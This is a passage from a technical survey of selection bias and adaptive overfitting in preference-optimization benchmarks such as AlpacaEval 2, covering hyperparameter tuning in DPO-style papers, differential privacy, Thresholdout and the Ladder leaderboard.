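| 0.25 | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

For both models, the values of γ rank in the same order on the two benchmarks, apart from one tie. Luck with particular prompts is unlikely to produce this agreement, so the effect of γ is almost certainly real. The tie is a minor exception to Chen and colleagues' report that the value chosen on either benchmark is always the best on the other. For Llama-3 on Arena-Hard, γ values of 0 and 0.1 both score 39.1, so someone who tuned there and picked 0 would get 26.93 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 27.55.

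The swap covers γ but not β. Still, the settings chosen on AlpacaEval 2 were used on Arena-Hard without further tuning, so the Arena-Hard scores are cleaner evidence for the method. On Arena-Hard, DICE raised Zephyr's score from 10.17 to 18.45 and Llama-3's from 22.32 to 39.13, so the gain doesn't come from selection on AlpacaEval 2.

The number of rounds is a harder case. A third round lowered the AlpacaEval 2 scores to 14.02 and 20.61. Each model lost nearly seven points, which was most of the reported gain. Chen and colleagues disclose this and point out that similar self-training methods also stop improving at about that stage, which is a decent reason to stop at two. But if the third round had raised the scores, the headline would presumably have been a three-round result, which is the sort of counterfactual Gelman and Loken had in mind.

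In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a model with DPO or SimPO, then start again from the SFT model and run DPO with the trained model as the reference. They searched for hyperparameters in two stages. In the first, they held the learning rate fixed and tried seven values of β for DPO, and two of β and six of γ for SimPO. In the second, they tried four more learning rates for each of the two best settings. If they ran every pair of β and γ, that makes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. This difference would create only a trivial selection bias, around 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 even with independent errors. A larger omission is that they don't name the data they used to score the runs in either stage.

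Their choice of range may matter more than the number of runs. For both of their Base models, the best β for DPO was 0.005, the lowest value they tried. The search in the SimPO paper went no lower than 0.01. The models were different, so this doesn't prove that the SimPO paper undertuned DPO, but a best value at the edge of a grid is a reason to extend the grid.

*AdaDPO* calls it "standard reporting practice" to evaluate every configuration on each benchmark and report the best one. It also reports results unfavorable to its method. On Arena-Hard, the best of DPO's 16 configurations scored 42.9 (95% interval 41.1–44.6), and AdaDPO's best configuration scored 41.5 (39.7–43.1). The intervals overlap, and the paper draws no conclusion from the difference.

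The equal budgets of 16 leave out a constant, C, that AdaDPO has and DPO lacks. AdaDPO multiplies part of DPO's loss by a factor that adapts to each pair, and C caps that factor. An additional experiment compared seven values of C on AlpacaEval 2, taking the better of two learning rates for each. The win rate was 43.7 at C = 1.5, 44.2 at 2, 40.5 at 2.5 and 34.9 at 10. *AdaDPO* describes performance as robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but scores within that range differ by 3.7 points, about twice the method's lead over DPO. All the main experiments used C = 2, the best of the seven values. The researchers may have fixed C before this comparison and happened to pick the best value, but if they fixed it afterwards, AdaDPO had a larger search than DPO.

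Other researchers do keep tuning and testing apart. For *REFA* (2024), Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues tuned on a separate split of the preference data.

### What data did SimPO's tuning use?

SimPO's appendix details the hyperparameter ranges that Meng and colleagues searched but doesn't state which data they used to choose among configurations, an important omission because many later papers copy the protocol. In preliminary experiments, they compared three batch sizes and one to three passes over the data. They then tried the same four learning rates for every method, along with its own hyperparameters: three values of β for DPO, and two of β and six of γ for SimPO. The paper also plots AlpacaEval 2 win rates against both β and γ, so the researchers saw benchmark scores for several settings at some point, but plots made for analysis don't prove that they tuned on those scores.

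In November 2024 a GitHub user, yakazimir (2024), asked whether the tuning had used a special validation set or the test split of UltraFeedback. Yu Meng replied that win rates on that split had correlated strongly with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in early experiments, so it could "in principle" be used for tuning. Meng added that the split has more prompts than AlpacaEval 2. The reply shows that a separate development set was available and worked, but it doesn't establish that the published settings were chosen using it.

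In the worst case, all the tuning used AlpacaEval 2. If the team ran every combination in each grid, SimPO had 48 configurations and DPO had 12. By the best-of-k calculation in the previous section, the extra 36 would inflate SimPO's lead over DPO by about a point if the configurations' errors were independent, and by about half a point if their correlation were 0.8. SimPO actually led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Two other methods had grids at least as large, R-DPO with 48 combinations and SLiC-HF with 64, and both trailed SimPO on the length-controlled win rate in all four setups. The size of the search therefore can't explain much of SimPO's lead, whatever data the tuning used.

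### When a language model proposes the methods

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) automated the search over loss functions. GPT-4 wrote a loss as code, the system trained a model with it and scored the model on MT-Bench, and GPT-4 saw the score before proposing the next loss. They tested about 100 losses this way, so the number of candidates is known, unlike in a whole research field.

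The top discovered loss scored 7.98 on MT-Bench, against 7.89 for DPO. Under the previous section's assumptions about MT-Bench grades, the best of 100 equally good losses would score 0.56 too high if the errors were independent and 0.25 too high if they had a correlation of 0.8. Many of the losses were probably bad, which would make the true bias smaller. Even so, a lead of 0.09 is no evidence that the search found a better loss than DPO.

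Lu and colleagues also tested a shortlist of losses on AlpacaEval 2, summarization and writing positive film reviews, none of which had guided the search. The loss they named DiscoPOP, which blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one, did not score highest on MT-Bench but did well across these other tasks. These results are much better evidence than scores from the search itself. Some bias remains because the new tasks helped decide which shortlisted loss got the name, but choosing among a handful of losses creates far less bias than choosing among 100.

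### Why researchers tune on benchmarks

Researchers could instead set aside some preference pairs and pick the configuration with the lowest loss on them, which needs no judge and takes very little compute. Mahadik and colleagues tested how well this works.

The study trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. Each size had 10 to 18 configurations, including the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β. Every model was evaluated on four chat benchmarks with an LLM judge, and on seven static benchmarks, which have fixed answers or rules and cover school maths and science, among other subjects. Including some further runs on Llama models and a second dataset, the study used nearly 12,000 GPU-hours.

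Tuning mattered more than DPO itself. One of the chat benchmarks used Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' scores translates into a probability of winning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best configuration scored about 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model.

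Most of the 295-point spread looks real, but some of it must be noise, since it is the gap between the highest and lowest of 16 scores. With 500 comparisons per rating, chance alone would spread 16 equally good models over about 55 points. Each rating used at least that many comparisons, with 500 prompts per opponent. Differences between training runs would add an unknown amount of noise, because each configuration was trained with only one seed.

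Settings tuned for one model or dataset didn't transfer reliably to another, so a researcher with a new model or dataset has to search again. The configuration that did best overall for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion one. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the core grid on UltraFeedback, the configuration that had done best on the first dataset came last for the two largest models.

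The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide for that search. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice by normalized regret, which is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing by the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. For the smallest model, it led to the worst configuration on chat. Across model sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and good chat scores was only 0.18.

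DPO loss is a poor guide to benchmark performance partly because the loss itself includes β, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But even with learning rates ranked separately within each β, the correlation with overall benchmark performance ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the model's implicit reward favours the chosen answer, tracked performance almost perfectly for the two smallest models but had no consistent relationship with it for the rest.

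Chat benchmarks were far more consistent with one another than static ones. The average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for static benchmarks. For models of 1.7 billion parameters and up, chat rankings also changed little with the judge. When Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same answers, the two rankings of the nine core configurations correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for these models. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too alike to tell apart.

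That agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks decided the rankings, though the judges may share biases. It is weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting, because both judges read the same answers to the same prompts. A configuration that happened to do well on those prompts, or in its single training run, would score well with both.

So researchers have good reason to tune on judged answers to open-ended prompts, but they don't have to use the prompts they will later report on. The problem in this study was using the loss as a measure, and Meng's reply on GitHub suggests that held-out prompts work well once a judge scores the answers. The UltraFeedback evaluation split has 1,961 examples by *AdaDPO*'s count. Judging all of them would cost more than twice as much as running AlpacaEval 2, while judging a random 805 would cost about the same as running it.

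## The theory of a reusable held-out set

Tuning on judged development prompts prevents a benchmark's scores from guiding the search, but selection bias then builds up in the development set. Whether they tune on the benchmark or the development set, researchers score a long series of models on the same few hundred prompts and let each score influence the next model. Since 2014, computer scientists working on adaptive data analysis have studied how long such a series can get before the scores become unreliable.

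In this field, a query is a request for an average over a whole population, such as a model's average score over that population. The usual answer is the model's score on the held-out set. Queries are adaptive when later ones depend on the answers to earlier ones.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a researcher fixes $k$ models before anyone draws the $n$ test prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's test score misses its population score by more than $\alpha$ is at most $2\exp(-2\alpha^2 n)$. By the union bound, the chance of at least one such miss is no larger than the $k$ separate chances added together:

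$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \alpha) \le 2k\exp(-2\alpha^2 n).$$

With 805 prompts and 95% confidence, this bound puts a single measured win rate within 4.8 points of its true value. For 100 models the margin is 7.2 points, and for 10,000 it is 9.0. Keeping the margin constant as the number of models $k$ increases only requires the test set to grow with $\log k$.

Both steps need a list of models that doesn't depend on the prompts. If model 101 was built from the first 100 scores, its choice depends on the prompts, and Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. One could extend the union bound to every model the researcher might have built, one for each possible set of earlier scores. These are Gelman and Loken's forking paths again. A hundred win rates on 805 prompts have $806^{100}$ possible outcomes, and a union bound over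 that many models guarantees accuracy only to within ±65 points.

### The majority-vote attack

A simple attack shows that reusing a held-out set can cause overfitting, which a loose bound alone doesn't prove. For example, a leaderboard might have 805 two-way questions with hidden answers and return the exact score of each submission.

1. The attacker submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each scores about 50%, give or take 1.8 points.
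2. The attacker reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50%, so a set with 49% right becomes one with 51% right.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of the 100 sets give, and submits the result.

After step 2, the average set is right on 51.4% of the questions, because a score typically lands about 0.8 standard errors from 50%. That is barely better than a coin, but the votes add up. On each question the right answer leads by 2.8 votes on average, against a random spread of 10 votes, and so it wins about 61% of the time. On new questions all the sets are still random guesses, and the true rate is 50%. In general, the final score on the reused questions is

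$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation is good while $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

| Sets of random guesses | Best single set | Majority vote | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.4% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 400 | 55.2% | 71.3% | 50% |
| 800 | 55.6% | 78.7% | 50% |

Picking the best set causes ordinary selection bias, which levels off quickly, but the vote's score keeps improving. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to overfit the held-out set.

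Blum and Hardt described a slightly weaker form of this attack, which discards sets that score below chance instead of reversing them and reaches about 58% in the same setting. They proved that the overstatement grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. They also ran the attack against the scoring procedure of the machine learning competition site Kaggle, using 4,000 hidden labels to compute the leaderboard score. That score became strongly biased, while the score on 8,000 other labels stayed near chance. Moderate rounding does not prevent the attack, because their theorem still holds if the returned scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 3.5 percentage points for 805 questions.

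*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) extends the attack to language model benchmarks, where a chat model's answers aren't guesses at a hidden label. The attack takes two existing models and uses a random rule to choose which one answers each prompt. Each rule produces a new "model" with a slightly different score, and a majority vote among the better rules produces the final one. Suppose two models each win half of 805 comparisons, and the judge's verdicts on them differ for half of the prompts. By the formula above, 100 rules (with the below-average ones reversed) would raise the win rate to about 58%, with no improvement on new prompts. Nobody tuning β does this on purpose, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes close to it.

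### How differential privacy limits overfitting

Each exact score gives away a little information about the held-out set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proposed limiting that information with a tool from privacy research. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

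$$P(M(S)\in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S')\in O) + \delta.$$

Differential privacy was originally meant for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. Applied to a benchmark, it requires that swapping one prompt for another hardly changes the probability of any result.

Adding random noise to a win rate makes it differentially private. One prompt can move a win rate over $n$ prompts by at most $1/n$, or 0.12 percentage points for 805 prompts, so Laplace noise (drawn from a symmetric distribution with exponential tails) of scale $b$ gives $\varepsilon = 1/(bn)$ and $\delta = 0$. Anything a researcher then produces from the noisy win rate, including the next model, is just as private, provided they have no other access to the prompts. The guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about how researchers think.

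To link privacy to overfitting, take $\delta = 0$ and let $\hat m$ be the model that a researcher chooses after seeing private answers.

1. Pick one prompt $x$ in the held-out set $S$ and imagine replacing it with a fresh prompt before the research starts.
2. By the definition, the replacement changes the chance of choosing any given model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.
3. After the replacement, $x$ had no influence on the choice. The chosen model's expected score on $x$ is then its population score.
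4. So the model's expected score on the original $x$ was at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its expected population score. The same goes for every prompt in $S$.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_S(\hat m) - s_P(\hat m)\big] \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

The left side is adaptive overfitting as defined earlier. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it can't exceed 5.1 points. Dwork and colleagues describe this result about averages as folklore among experts. They added a proof that the gap is also small with high probability, which matters to someone who has only one held-out set.

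However, privacy losses accumulate. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers that each have a loss of $\varepsilon$ have a total loss of $100\varepsilon$. To keep the total at 0.05 on 805 prompts, each answer would need noise with a scale of about 250 percentage points. A tighter accounting, which allows a small $\delta$, makes the total for $k$ answers grow with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the noise falls to about 75 points, which is still too large to measure any win rate.

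### Thresholdout

Noise on every answer is wasteful if most answers contain no overfitting to correct. The same team's second paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that draws on the held-out set only when it has to. Researchers can study the training set freely, but only the algorithm sees the held-out set. It has a threshold $T$, such as 4 points, and a budget $B$. For each query:

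1. Thresholdout calculates two estimates of the same quantity, one on the training set and one on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with $T$ plus random noise. The noise stops a researcher from working out the held-out score by probing for the exact point at which the response changes.
3. If the gap is smaller than the noisy threshold, it returns the training estimate unchanged.
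4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out estimate plus fresh noise, redraws part of the threshold's noise, and subtracts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the first estimate comes from development prompts, and a configuration wins 32% there and 31% on the held-out prompts. Thresholdout will probably return 32%, and the researcher learns only that the two figures are close. If another configuration wins 38% on the development prompts and 31% on the held-out prompts, Thresholdout probably returns 31% plus some noise, which uses one unit of budget. The budget limits only the number of these corrections. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

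Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on random data in which no attribute could predict the label. They drew 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random binary label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough on both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then selected the 500 with the strongest training correlations and built a classifier that took a simple vote among them. This is close to the majority-vote attack, but it is also a fairly normal way to build a classifier. With ordinary reuse of the held-out set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%.

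When the analyst could use the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to it. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points, because the algorithm returns the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the held-out accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real correlation with the label, and a vote among just those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout hadn't hidden the real signal.

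These experiments are better evidence for the idea than for the theorem behind it, because the team used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. In the proof, a threshold of 4 points corresponds to a tolerance of 5.3 points, and answering even 100 queries at that tolerance would require nearly five million held-out cases.

### Why the cost is about √k

When every answer gets ordinary noise and the total privacy level over $k$ queries is $\varepsilon$, the noise on each answer is about $\sqrt k/(n\varepsilon)$. Overfitting stays below $\alpha$ if $\varepsilon$ is about $\alpha$, and the noise also stays below $\alpha$ if $n$ is about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$. The next table compares this with other results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors except the $\log k$ in the first row.

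| Setting | Prompts needed for $k$ queries to within $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, queries fixed in advance | $\log k/\alpha^2$ |
| Exact averages, adaptive queries | $k/\alpha^2$ |
| Noisy answers, first version (2015) | $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$ |
| Noisy answers, improved analysis (2015) | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ |
| Best known method (November 2026) | $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ |
| Minimum for any method | $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ |

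Dwork and colleagues proved the first √k result. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) improved it to $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, and showed more generally that private answers that are accurate on the sample are also accurate for the population.

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first lower bound in 2014, showing that no efficient method can answer about $n^3$ adaptive queries from $n$ samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this to $n^2$, so $k$ queries need about $\sqrt k$ samples. Its proof uses codes invented to trace pirated films, which let a distributor give each customer a slightly different copy and identify who leaked a pirated one. In the proof, an analyst asks queries whose answers reveal which items are in the sample, then asks one on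 which those items are unrepresentative.

This result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does, and it covers methods that run in reasonable time. Slower methods can answer far more queries, unless the data has very many dimensions, in which case the limit applies to them too. The limit applies to methods that must answer every query accurately, and Blum and Hardt avoided it with a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements.

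For years, the best known method needed more samples than the best general lower bound by a factor of $1/\alpha$. Lyu and Talwar (2024) explain in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that a lower bound of $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ was known only for methods whose answers also match the sample average. They called closing the gap an important open question. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) closed it in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* with a method that needs about $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ samples, and they verified their results in the proof checker Lean.

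The new bound doesn't show that 805 prompts are enough for 100 queries with a tolerance of 5 points. For these values, $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ is only 600, compared with 4,000 for $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$. But the theorem multiplies the 600 by an unspecified power of a logarithm, and at 95% confidence that logarithm is about 11.

Every method in the table with √k scaling adds randomness. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that the randomness is necessary in the worst case. An analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method, including one that rounds its answers, fail after roughly $n$ queries, whereas efficient randomized methods can handle about $n^2$.

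The number of rounds matters as well as the number of queries. A grid of 16 configurations fixed in advance is one round, however many scores it produces. The two-stage search that Pan and colleagues ran for Pre-DPO had two rounds, since the first set of scores determined which settings entered the second. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that an analyst who knows the number of rounds in advance can also calculate a limit on the error in advance. With $r$ rounds, Dwork and colleagues need about $r\log k/\alpha^2$ samples. A search with two or three stages therefore needs far fewer samples than it would if every score were treated as a separate adaptive step.

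### What this means for 805 prompts

Thresholdout doesn't fit preference optimization directly. For an image classifier, training accuracy and held-out accuracy estimate the same quantity. A DPO run produces a training loss and a reward accuracy, and neither is a win rate. The difference between either of them and an AlpacaEval score would exceed almost any threshold, which would soon use up the budget.

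Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from anywhere. A natural source is a development set scored with the same judge and the same reference model, but its prompts also have to be of the same kind as the held-out prompts. UltraFeedback's evaluation split may rank configurations much as AlpacaEval 2 does, but if win rates on it are 6 points higher, a 4-point threshold would flag nearly every model as overfitted.

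Splitting AlpacaEval's own prompts at random would solve that problem, but with about 400 prompts in each half, an ordinary model's two win rates would differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time. Since the errors of different configurations are correlated, an unlucky split could push most of them over the threshold at once. Querying each model's lead over a fixed baseline instead of its win rate would cancel some of the shared error.

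The theory also requires the score to be a simple average, as raw win rates are. The length-controlled win rate instead comes from a regression fitted to all the verdicts at once. Bassily and colleagues extended the theory to scores that aren't averages, but only if changing one prompt moves the score by at most $1/n$, which would have to be checked for the regression.

Suppose all of that works. The guarantees for 100 win rates at 95% confidence are then as follows:

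| Procedure with 805 held-out prompts | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, all models fixed in advance | ±7.2 points |
| Exact scores in two rounds, with a new half of the prompts for each | ±10.2 points |
| Gaussian noise on every score | ±64 points |
| Exact scores, with eight new prompts for each model | ±72 points |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 1 | ±414 points |

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) gives an explicit formula for the Gaussian noise margin, calculated here with the amount of noise that gives the smallest margin. At 100 queries, the formula requires about 33,000 prompts to reach ±10 points. Using new prompts for every model would require about 41,000, so adding noise saves only about a fifth of the prompts. The Thresholdout margin follows from the original theorem and is useless because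 it exceeds 100 points, the largest possible error in a win rate.

Better proofs could improve some of these numbers. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) tightened the constants enough that adding noise outperforms using fresh prompts on much smaller data sets than before. But bounds with explicit constants can still be weak. A theorem for Laplace noise in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (2021) would require about 2.5 million prompts to answer 100 queries to within 10 points.

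Rogers and colleagues tested how loose the proven error bounds were by attacking both algorithms on 5,000 samples. For Gaussian noise, the bound was at most 2.5 times the error their attack achieved, even after 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the gap was large and grew with the number of queries, which suggests that the algorithm is much safer than its theorem implies. Both theorems also assume an analyst who, unlike ordinary researchers, is trying to overfit.

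The most usable guarantee for a few hundred prompts is probably Guess and Check, which Rogers and colleagues designed to be usable in practice. A researcher uses any method to estimate a score on development data and states a margin of error. The algorithm then checks this claim against the held-out set. If the claim passes, the researcher gets back only their own estimate and margin. When every earlier claim has passed, only one sequence of answers could have led to the current claim, so the union bound must cover hardly more cases than if every model had been fixed in advance. If the check uses Hoeffding's inequality, the hundredth claim on 805 prompts would need a margin of about 9.3 points plus the gap between the development and held-out estimates. Each failed claim widens the later margins.

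A 9-point error margin is still larger than SimPO's largest lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. But that margin applies to raw win rates, and the lead of one model over another on the same prompts usually has a smaller error.

Thresholdout, Guess and Check and the noisy leaderboards also need someone to keep the held-out set private and count the total queries from all research groups. AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions are public, and anyone who can pay for the judge can calculate exact scores on them as often as they like.

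## Leaderboards that report only improvements, and what several criteria change

Unlike AlpacaEval 2, a competition site like Kaggle can choose how much each score reveals. The methods in the previous section needed so many prompts because they had to answer every query accurately. Leaderboard readers mostly want to know the best score so far, which is easier to provide. In 2015, Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to report that score, and its guarantee weakens very slowly as submissions accumulate.

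### How the Ladder works

The host keeps a hidden test set and fixes a step size η, such as 2 points. For each submission:

1. The host calculates the model's score on the hidden set.
2. If the score beats the displayed best by more than η, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result.
3. If not, the display stays the same.

Suppose the display shows 30. A model that scores 31.5 changes nothing, and one that scores 32.7 raises the display to 32. A third model scores 33.5, which again changes nothing, so its developer learns only that it did not beat 34.

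The displayed score has to stay close to the best population score among the models submitted so far. The leaderboard error is the largest difference between the two at any point. Models that don't set a record don't need an accurate score.

The proof counts forking paths, which were far too numerous when every score was exact. The Ladder's display can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, so anyone can reconstruct its whole history from a short list of which submissions raised it and to what value. After $k$ submissions there are at most $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$ such histories. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model that could appear in one of them gives

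$$P(\text{error} > \varepsilon + \eta) \le \exp\!\big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + (1/\eta + 2)\log(4k/\eta) + 1\big).$$

A smaller step makes the display more precise but allows more histories. The best compromise has an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

For 805 prompts and 100 submissions, that expression is 0.24, or 24 points, before constants. The full inequality gives ±35 points at 95% confidence, with a step of about 11 points. A leaderboard with that step wouldn't show SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO. The ±35-point margin is about half the ±64 points for adding noise to every score, but it is still too wide for comparing DPO variants.

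The Ladder has an advantage when there are many submissions. For a margin of ±10 points, the inequality requires about 34,000 prompts for 100 submissions and 51,000 for 10,000. Adding noise to every score requires about 33,000 prompts for 100 submissions, but roughly ten times as many for 10,000 submissions.

Hardt (2017) reduced the error to about $n^{-0.4}$ by adding noise to both the comparison and the displayed score in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. With 805 prompts and 100 submissions, the new expression is 0.21 before constants, so the gain is small at this scale. Hardt also proved that a leaderboard can't beat $n^{-1/3}$ if it displays scores very close to the real ones. The proof uses an attacker who already knows some of the answers. The attacker gets those wrong at first and corrects a few at a time, which can make each new random submission look like a record and so keep the feedback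 coming.

### Tests of the Ladder

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also built a version that calculates the step from the test results. It updates the display when a model beats the current best by more than one standard error of their difference on the same test cases. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, that step is about 1.1 points on 805 prompts. This is far more practical than a step of 11 points, but they describe the test as a heuristic, and their theorem doesn't cover it.

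They ran the majority-vote attack against this version, with the same 4,000 hidden labels as in their successful attack on Kaggle's scoring procedure. To make the attack stronger, they combined only the random submissions that had set records. The Ladder's final score was still off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random guess. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker has few submissions to combine. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a similar simulation with 200 hidden items and 8,000 queries. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs when the host returned every score, and in none when the host used a Ladder.

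Blum and Hardt then replayed a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. Kaggle had used 3,600 test cases for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. Replacing Kaggle's scores with the Ladder's barely changed either ranking. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped.

This replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a normal competition. The leading submissions did slightly better on the final test cases than on the public ones, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent, and the replay can't show whether the Ladder prevents it.

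### Several accounts

The simplest way to run a full leaderboard is to give each team its own Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that this assumes nobody has several accounts. They also suggest a more cautious design that avoids this assumption by using one Ladder for each rank.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, worked out how much extra accounts weaken the first design. With $M$ accounts, the error bound becomes

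$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{M\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

The guarantee's error bound has the number of submissions inside a logarithm and the number of accounts outside it. For 805 prompts and 100 submissions, Zheng's version of the guarantee is ±27 points with one account and ±42 with five. Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, rounded to the nearest step, so the Ladder offers no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

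Exact ranks can also reveal the answers. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and submits from whichever account is behind. If that account overtakes the other, the change was correct. Repeating this eventually gives the attacker every answer.

An attacker can exploit the self-adjusting version even with one account. The attacker starts with half the answers set to 0 and half to 1, then swaps one 0 with one 1 in each submission. Two such submissions differ on only two test cases, so the standard error of their difference is only about $\sqrt2/n$. A swap that corrects both answers improves the score by $2/n$, which is enough to update the display.

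Preference optimization research resembles the case with a new account for every submission. Each paper publishes exact scores for its own method and its baselines, even when none is a record, and other groups read them. Private testing on Chatbot Arena also gives one developer several attempts that the public can't see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends a strict cap on private variants and permanent publication of every tested variant's score. The cap is consistent with the Ladder's approach, but publishing every score releases scores that a Ladder would withhold, even though it also exposes selective reporting.

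### Do researchers already behave like a Ladder?

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to explain informally why people often reuse test sets without much harm. If researchers check only whether a new model scores well above the previous best, they "effectively simulate our algorithm". Small differences then don't influence later work, and the test set can support a very large number of attempts.

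In at least some settings, researchers can make progress without exact scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found that AI research agents did as well when told only whether each model was a new best.

But researchers in this field see exact scores, and they often treat small gains as progress. Xu and colleagues found that the top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of the current leaders' scores. In preference optimization, the 0.66-point lead over SimPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* wouldn't count as an improvement even with a 1.1-point step. A researcher who plots win rate against β also learns from the scores of every losing configuration.

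The argument also assumes, less obviously, that there is only one ranking. Allouah and Duchi showed in September 2026 what can go wrong when there are several.

### Frontier capacity

Suppose a benchmark measures several criteria, and users can weight them as they like. For each weighting, the leaderboard has to report the best score so far. Allouah and Duchi illustrate the problem with three models and two criteria, both measured as losses, so lower is better:

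| Weighting | Model A (0.1, 0.9) | Model B (0.4, 0.4) | Model C (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria equally | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second criterion only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The models are submitted in alphabetical order. B beats A by 0.1 under equal weights, and C beats both A and B by at least 0.3 when only the second criterion counts. A leaderboard that always weights the criteria equally would never record C as an improvement.

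Frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence in which every new model becomes best in this way. If $b_t$ is the list of losses for model $t$, the sequence needs, for each new model, some allowed weighting $w_t$ with

$$w_t\cdot(b_s - b_t) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every earlier model } s.$$

The margin of improvement is γ, and the three models form a sequence of length three at γ = 0.1. With a single criterion and losses between 0 and 1, a sequence at that margin can contain at most 11 models. Each extra criterion raises this limit by 10 if users can look at only one criterion at a time, but the limit can grow exponentially with the number of criteria if users can mix them freely.

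A large capacity makes the leaderboard's job as hard as answering arbitrary adaptive queries. The proof turns any such query into a submission:

1. The analyst chooses a long sequence of loss profiles in advance, each with a weighting under which it beats all its predecessors by γ.
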